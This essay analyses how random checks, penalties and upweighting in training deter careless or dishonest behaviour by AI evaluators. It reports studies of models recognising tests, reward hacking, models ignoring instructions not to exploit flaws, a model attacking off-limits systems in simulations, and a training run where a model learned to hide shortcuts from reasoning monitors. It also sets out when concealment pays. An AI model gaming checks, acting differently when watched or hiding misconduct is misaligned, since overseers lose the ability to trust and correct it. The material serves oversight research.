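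Large developers check more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 automated investigations of the model's behaviour. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, judged the results. Across the whole assessment, the tests generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and experts read hundreds.

A random sample of a few hundred transcripts is enough for a useful estimate of an AI judge's error rate. If people checked 300 and agreed with the judge on all of them, its error rate would probably be below 1 percent. But Anthropic's experts selected transcripts in various ways, so that calculation does not directly apply to their checks. Searching for the most worrying cases can uncover more problems than a random sample of the same size, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

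Random checks could also reveal whether a judge favours its own developer's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe a method in which AI graders score many transcripts from a model's ordinary use to calculate overall rates of bad behaviour, while people inspect a smaller sample. If the sample is random, prediction-powered inference can combine the AI scores with the human findings.

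### What deterrence requires of a model

An AI model has no wage to lose, so a check changes its behaviour only if the result affects the model in some other way. The developer might train the model on the result, or use it to decide which version of the model to keep. If the result is only reported as a statistic, the check provides an estimate but does not deter the model. A model might take more care if its instructions mention checks, but only if training has taught it to respond to such information.

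If people check 3,000 of an AI evaluator's million grades, the other 997,000 get no human feedback, so the effect of training depends partly on how heavily it weights the checked grades. The fraction checked matters less when choosing between versions of the evaluator, because all copies of a model share the same learned parameters, so a sample of their work is evidence about every copy.

Suppose one version of an evaluator errs in 1 percent of cases and another in 2 percent. If people check 3,000 grades from each, they will find about 30 errors in one sample and 60 in the other, so they will almost always keep the better version. This is true whether each version has produced ten thousand grades or a billion. If the error rates were 0.1 and 0.2 percent, people would expect to find three errors and six, and the worse version would do at least as well by luck about one time in five.

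Both training and selection work well only if the checked cases look like the unchecked ones. If a model can recognize a check, training may improve its behaviour only during checks, and selection may favour versions that are good at recognizing them. Deterrence also becomes harder, as with the cleaner who hears the supervisor's car. If the model recognizes half the checks, the loss needed to deter it rises from 333 to 667 times the gain.

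Checks also give a misleading estimate of an evaluator's error rate if it behaves differently when checked. If an evaluator makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 ordinary grades but avoids 90 percent of these mistakes when checked, the chance of finding the mistake in 3,000 checks falls from 95 to 26 percent. More checks would measure more precisely how the evaluator behaves when checked, but the developer wants to know how it behaves the rest of the time.

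Developers can largely prevent an evaluator from recognizing checks by choosing which grades to check after it has finished its ordinary work. The task can't reveal a check that nobody has decided to make yet. The problem is mainly with staged tests, including planted faults. Developers still need these tests before release, when there is no ordinary work to sample, and for situations too rare or dangerous to wait for.

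### How often models recognize a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

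Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the questions revealed what to look for. The measurement also has problems. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and authorship accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings. Many of the test transcripts contained short questions and answers, which may be easier to identify as tests than ordinary grading work.

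Other researchers check whether a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. Li and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models. These rates depend heavily on the tests, so comparisons between studies mean little.

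OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the type of test matters. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of AI and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final step while another AI simulated the computer system's responses. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. Several models had done the original work, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. OpenAI puts more weight on a comparison in which an AI judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart.

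Apollo Research found mentions of a test much more often when it ran a near-final version of Astra in environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. They appeared in the model's reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

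Remarks in the reasoning give only a lower limit on how often a model recognizes a test, since it may do so without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for signs of this. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the results, reports signs in about 29 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. When Anthropic classified individual turns in the conversations, internal activity suggested unexpressed awareness in 6.5 percent of them, while the model expressed awareness in only 1.1 percent, so a developer who relied on the model's remarks would have missed most of the cases.

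Recognizing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor. The reduction was about 57 percent among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so expressed awareness does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models behaved differently on safety-related tasks after researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness.

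A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack off-limits systems in simulated cybersecurity tasks, often after considering that the tasks might be simulated. The institute could not yet say how much this influenced the attacks. A developer therefore cannot assume that a test result is either an upper or a lower limit on how badly the model will behave in real use.

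### Unannounced checks on AI developers

Surprise inspections could also cover the companies that build and run AI evaluators. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent experts would work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The experts could arrive at random times within an agreed period, so that the developer has less opportunity to select documents or influence what staff do beforehand.

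Charnock and colleagues nevertheless prefer the experts to be there continuously. Unannounced visits would be hard to organize because developers need time to vet visitors, prepare secure equipment and make staff available. Developers might also have to interrupt large training runs. Surprise also adds little when the evidence is hard to change before a visit. Where a continuous presence is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular reviews, and extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

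Checks can remain unpredictable even when experts are continuously present. An expert who already has access could choose at random each morning which grading records to open, and the developer would have no visit to prepare for. But experts who stay for a long time may lose some of their independence. Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues from outside the developer periodically review the experts' findings. These reviews would also help if familiarity makes the experts less attentive, as it seems to have done with Florida's restaurant inspectors.

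## Can heavier penalties or training weights make up for rare checks?

If people check 3,000 of an AI evaluator's million grades, careless grading benefits the evaluator on average unless the loss when caught is more than 333 times the gain. One remedy is to make the loss that large, an approach economists have debated for human offenders since 1968. Developers can try something similar in training by giving extra weight to the few cases that people check.

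### A small chance of a large fine

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. A government can discourage them by raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment. Raising a fine costs almost nothing, but catching more offenders takes more police, courts and equipment. For the seven major types of felony, American governments spent about $500 per reported offence in 1965.

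Suppose 1,000 factories can each gain $1,000 by dumping waste in a river, and an inspection costs $200. The government could inspect half of the factories and fine offenders $2,000, or inspect one in a hundred and fine them $100,000. The expected fine is $1,000 either way, just enough to cancel the gain. Inspections cost $100,000 under the first policy and $2,000 under the second. If all the factories obey, nobody pays the large fine. On this reasoning, fines should be as large as possible and inspections very rare.

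### Why rare, severe penalties can fail

A factory owner with $20,000 can lose no more than that to a $100,000 fine, so the government has to inspect her factory with a probability of at least 5 percent to deter her, however large the official fine is. Prison can punish people beyond what they can pay, but it is expensive. The United States spent about $1 billion on prisons and other corrections in 1965, a third of what it spent on police, prosecution and courts.

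Severe penalties also make inspectors' mistakes more harmful. Suppose the inspector who flags 60 percent of bad work and 20 percent of good work checks people who would each gain 1 from doing bad work. With a checking probability of 12.5 percent, a penalty of 20 is enough to deter bad work, and one honest person in 40 wrongly loses 20. If the checking probability is 0.1 percent, the penalty has to be 2,500, and one honest person in 5,000 wrongly loses that much. Honest people lose 0.5 on average in both cases, but the standard deviation of their losses rises from 3 to 35. An employer would have to offer higher pay for people who dislike risk to accept the job with rarer checks.

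If every offence carries the maximum penalty, offenders have no reason to choose a lesser offence. Suppose the fine for any dumping is $100,000, the chance of an inspection is 1 percent, and an owner would gain $900 by dumping a barrel or $1,500 by emptying a whole tank. The expected fine is $1,000 for either, so she would expect to lose $100 by dumping the barrel but gain $500 by emptying the tank, and she empties the tank. If the fine for a barrel were only $20,000, she would expect to gain $700 by dumping the barrel, which is more than she would gain from the tank, so she would dump the barrel instead.

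Offenders can also respond to heavier penalties by hiding their offences better. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, points out that a longer sentence for securities fraud discourages some fraud but gives those who still commit it more reason to conceal it. The effort they put into concealment is a pure waste for society. One of his examples is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which destroyed documents about its client Enron just before an official investigation.

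This incentive can be especially strong after an inspection has begun. Before then, both factory owners face an expected fine of $1,000, so halving the chance of being caught is worth $500 to either. Once an inspector has found the waste, an owner would pay a bribe of up to the full fine, which is $2,000 for one owner and $100,000 for the other. Rare, severe penalties therefore make the kind of collusion Tirole described harder to prevent.

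Punishing cover-ups as well has mixed effects, because it gives people who still cover up an offence more reason to hide the cover-up. Sanchirico prefers procedures that make hiding harder by exploiting people's limited memory and fragile agreements. For example, two people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other if investigators question them separately.

Finally, the certainty of punishment may deter people more than its severity. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed this. His model can explain it only if offenders like taking risks, but other explanations are that they act on impulse, like some of the call centre workers, or don't know the penalties. Sanchirico cites a 2004 review by Robinson and Darley that found no general deterrent effect from changing criminal laws or sentences, but allowed that changes in policing might have one. Another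 review Sanchirico cites, by Levitt and Miles, concluded that deterrence explains a substantial part of the pattern of crime, though far from all of it. If an inspector cannot commit to a checking rule, a larger penalty may also lead her to check less without reducing violations.

### Giving audited cases more weight in training

Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, the developer's system scores each attempt with a reward or penalty, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

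Suppose a flaw in the automatic scoring gives an AI evaluator a reward of 0.05 for each careless grade. People audit 1 percent of its grades and impose a penalty of 1 on each careless one they find. The average penalty for a careless grade is then 0.01, which is less than the reward, so training makes careless grading more common.

Upweighting corrects this by multiplying the training signal from each audited case by 1/p, where p is the checking probability. When p is 0.01, a penalty of 1 becomes 100, so the average penalty is 0.01 × 100, or 1, the same as if people audited every grade. Survey statisticians use the same correction when some groups are less likely than others to be in a sample.

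The average is now correct, but individual penalties vary enormously. A careless grade receives a penalty of 1/p with probability p and otherwise nothing, so the variance is

p × (1/p)² − 1² = (1 − p)/p

When p is 0.01, this is 99. The average over n careless grades has a standard error of √(99/n), so reducing it to 0.1 takes 9,900 careless grades, of which people audit about 99. The table repeats the calculation for other audit rates.

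| Share audited | Weight | Variance | Careless grades needed | Of these, audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 900 | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.3% | 333 | 332 | 33,233 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 99,900 | 100 |

However rare the audits are, people need to catch about 100 careless grades to estimate the average penalty this precisely. Audits of good grades don't count towards the 100, so if one grade in 1,000 is careless, people must audit about 100,000 grades.

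Training also updates the model after each batch of examples. If a batch contains 100 careless grades and people audit 1 percent of grades at random, there is a 37 percent chance of no penalty, a 37 percent chance of one and a 26 percent chance of more. The model receives no correction after some batches and a very large one after others, which can disrupt whatever else it is learning. Smaller updates average out these differences but slow training.

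Prediction-powered inference can reduce the noise if a second AI evaluator scores every case and the upweighted audits correct its penalties. If that evaluator detects 90 percent of careless grades, the variance falls from 99 to 9.9 and the average is still correct. But the variance is still 99 for any kind of carelessness that it never detects.

Upweighting corrects only for the rarity of checks. A weight of 100 also multiplies the penalty for each false alarm by 100, and it does nothing about faults that checkers miss. The weight must also match the true checking probability. If most careless grades occur where people audit only 0.1 percent of the work, a weight of 100 produces an average penalty of 0.1 instead of 1.

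### How caps and rescaling undo the weights

Training systems often limit rewards so that no single case can change the model too much. If the system clips every penalty at 10, the penalty of 100 becomes 10, and the average penalty for a careless grade falls from 1 to 0.1. A limit of 1 reduces the average to 0.01, the same as without upweighting. A limit also gives minor and serious faults the same penalty if both exceed it, so training no longer favours the minor one.

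Another common method normalizes the rewards in each batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If rewards differ only because of audits, the result is the same whether each penalty is 1 or 100.

When other rewards vary too, the weight still has some effect, but the effect is uneven. Suppose the other rewards in a batch of 100 have a standard deviation of 1, and one case gets a penalty of 100. The standard deviation rises to about 10, so normalizing cuts the penalty to about 10 and shrinks every other reward to a tenth of its size. In a batch with no audits, rewards keep their full size, so the mistaken reward for careless grading counts ten times as much as it does in the batch with the penalty.

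A developer can avoid this by applying the weights after clipping or normalizing, but that brings back the large updates those methods are meant to prevent. Auditing more cases is safer because it reduces the weight needed.

### A threat nobody carries out

Becker's large fine works best when people hear about it, imagine paying it and obey, so that nobody has to pay. But ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model only through rewards and penalties that the developer applies, so a penalty that never occurs has no effect on training, however large it is. An average of 1 also guarantees nothing at any given moment. With a 1 percent audit rate, the model collects the reward of 0.05 for about 100 careless grades between penalties, and careless grading may become more common in the meantime.

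A model can still generalize from the penalties it does receive. Penalties for careless grading in biology may make it more careful in chemistry, though it may instead learn to be careful only when it recognizes an evaluation.

Instructions may achieve little when rewards favour disobeying them. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), researchers told language models about flaws in a programming environment and explicitly asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit the flaws anyway during reinforcement learning, which rewarded doing so. The experiment did not directly test deterrence, because the researchers did not threaten a penalty.

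### Learning when rewards are often hidden

A monitored Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that sees only some of its rewards. The agent moves between situations by choosing actions, each action earns a reward, and a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. Hidden rewards still count towards how well the agent has done. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) compares hiding the rewards to a supervisor leaving the room. The task is the same, and she would give the same rewards if she were there.

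They proved that the number of steps their learning method needs grows at most in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. Cutting that chance from 100 to 5 percent therefore raises the bound twentyfold. They also showed, in a simpler setting, that this dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a treasure chest with a reward of 1. Touching a snake carried a penalty of 10, as did entering certain squares, but the squares' penalty was never shown. Pressing a button turned on a monitor, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step and showed the other rewards only 5 percent of the time. The agent learned slowly but found the best cautious route. It sought out rewards it had not yet seen, and if it still had not seen one after enough attempts, it assumed that reward was as low as possible. An older method kept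 sending its agent onto the squares with hidden penalties. Giving the new agent the monitor's rules in advance reduced the steps it needed by 30 percent.

Optimism about hidden rewards can also fail. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An agent that assumes both coins are very valuable takes the nearer one and never learns that the large one is worth more.

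*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tested three ways of handling hidden rewards with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one. It could see these rewards only if it asked for monitoring, which carried a penalty of 0.2 each time.

| Treatment of hidden rewards | What the robot learned |
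|---|---|
| Count them as zero | To ask for monitoring all the time |
| Ignore those cases | To ask for monitoring whenever it watered |
| Predict them from the rewards it had seen | To water well and stop asking |

Because hidden rewards counted as zero, watering seemed worthwhile to the robot only when it could see the result, which made monitoring attractive. If checks mostly brought penalties, an agent trained under the same rule would learn to avoid being checked.

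Predicting hidden rewards worked best here, but the predictions could be wrong in situations the monitor never covered, and these errors led to undesirable behaviour. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this risk by training several predictors and making the agent plan for the most pessimistic predictions. An AI evaluator trained on human audits is the same kind of predictor, so developers should be most cautious about its scores for work unlike anything people have audited.

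These agents have a reason to seek monitoring and learn from it, because their goal includes the rewards they cannot see. A developer cannot assume that an AI model has the same reason, and a model that gets more reward when nobody checks does not.

### Where to check a long chain of reasoning

A developer who audits only a model's final answers may not be able to tell which earlier step to penalize. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how quickly evidence about an early step fades. Suppose each later step preserves at most a share η of the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step. After k more steps, at most η^k of the difference is left, so the number of final answers needed to detect it grows exponentially with k. With n final answers, the furthest step back that a developer can reliably judge is about

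ln(n × Δ²)/ln(1/η)

where Δ² measures how different the good and bad steps were at first. With a million answers and Δ² at 0.1, this is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of answers when η is 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

Having the model attempt each problem many times doesn't help much either, because its attempts often share the same mistakes. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, 500 attempts are equivalent to only about five independent ones. In a test of a language model on school mathematics problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and the equivalent number of independent attempts levelled off at about two.

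Checking intermediate steps solves the problem because the evidence only has to last until the next check. A chain of 300 steps needs at least two intermediate checks if the limit is 110 steps, and nine if it is 32. When every step loses evidence at the same rate, even spacing is best for the step that is hardest to judge. In a simulated 20-step chain with three checks, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40 to 47 percent compared with random spacing or with placing the checks mainly at the beginning or end. Emadi recommends putting checks closer together where steps lose evidence faster.

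This is consistent with the case for random inspections, because nobody in Emadi's model tries to avoid them. If an AI model could learn that people always check steps 5, 10 and 15, it might do the other steps less carefully. A developer could instead let the AI model finish, choose a random number from 1 to 5, and check that step and every fifth one after it. Each step would then have a one in five chance of being checked, and consecutive checks would be five steps apart.

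How a developer combines the scores for individual steps also matters. On 100-step chains, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right will average 99 correct steps but get the whole chain right only 37 percent of the time. Of 50 chains of reasoning that Emadi examined, 16 percent had at least four fifths of their steps right and still reached the wrong answer. Penalizing each faulty step separately may therefore understate the harm from an error that ruins everything after it.

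### When penalties teach a model to hide the evidence

People or AI evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but penalizing those signs can remove them without stopping the misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well instead of doing it properly. Open discussion of the shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

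Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking appeared 61 percent less often, while features suggesting hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number that the model took without saying so roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged by the model's words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

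The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first run.

The deterrence condition shows why a larger penalty is a poor remedy. Suppose a shortcut gains the model 0.3, and an evaluator flags 90 percent of the shortcuts the model discloses, 10 percent of those it hides and 5 percent of honest work. A penalty above 0.3/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.35, makes disclosed shortcuts worse for the model than honest work. For hidden shortcuts, the penalty has to exceed 0.3/(0.10 − 0.05), or 6. With any penalty between these values, the model does best by taking shortcuts and hiding them. Giving checked episodes more weight in training cannot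 fix this, because it only reproduces the effect of having the same evaluator check everything.

Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But the reasoning may stop being informative even without such a penalty. In UK AISI's experiments, a model penalized for drifting too far from its original behaviour learned to exploit the flaws without its reasoning reflecting this. Another model, trained without the drift penalty, also exploited the flaws, but its reasoning matched what it did. This compares only two runs, so the difference may have another cause.
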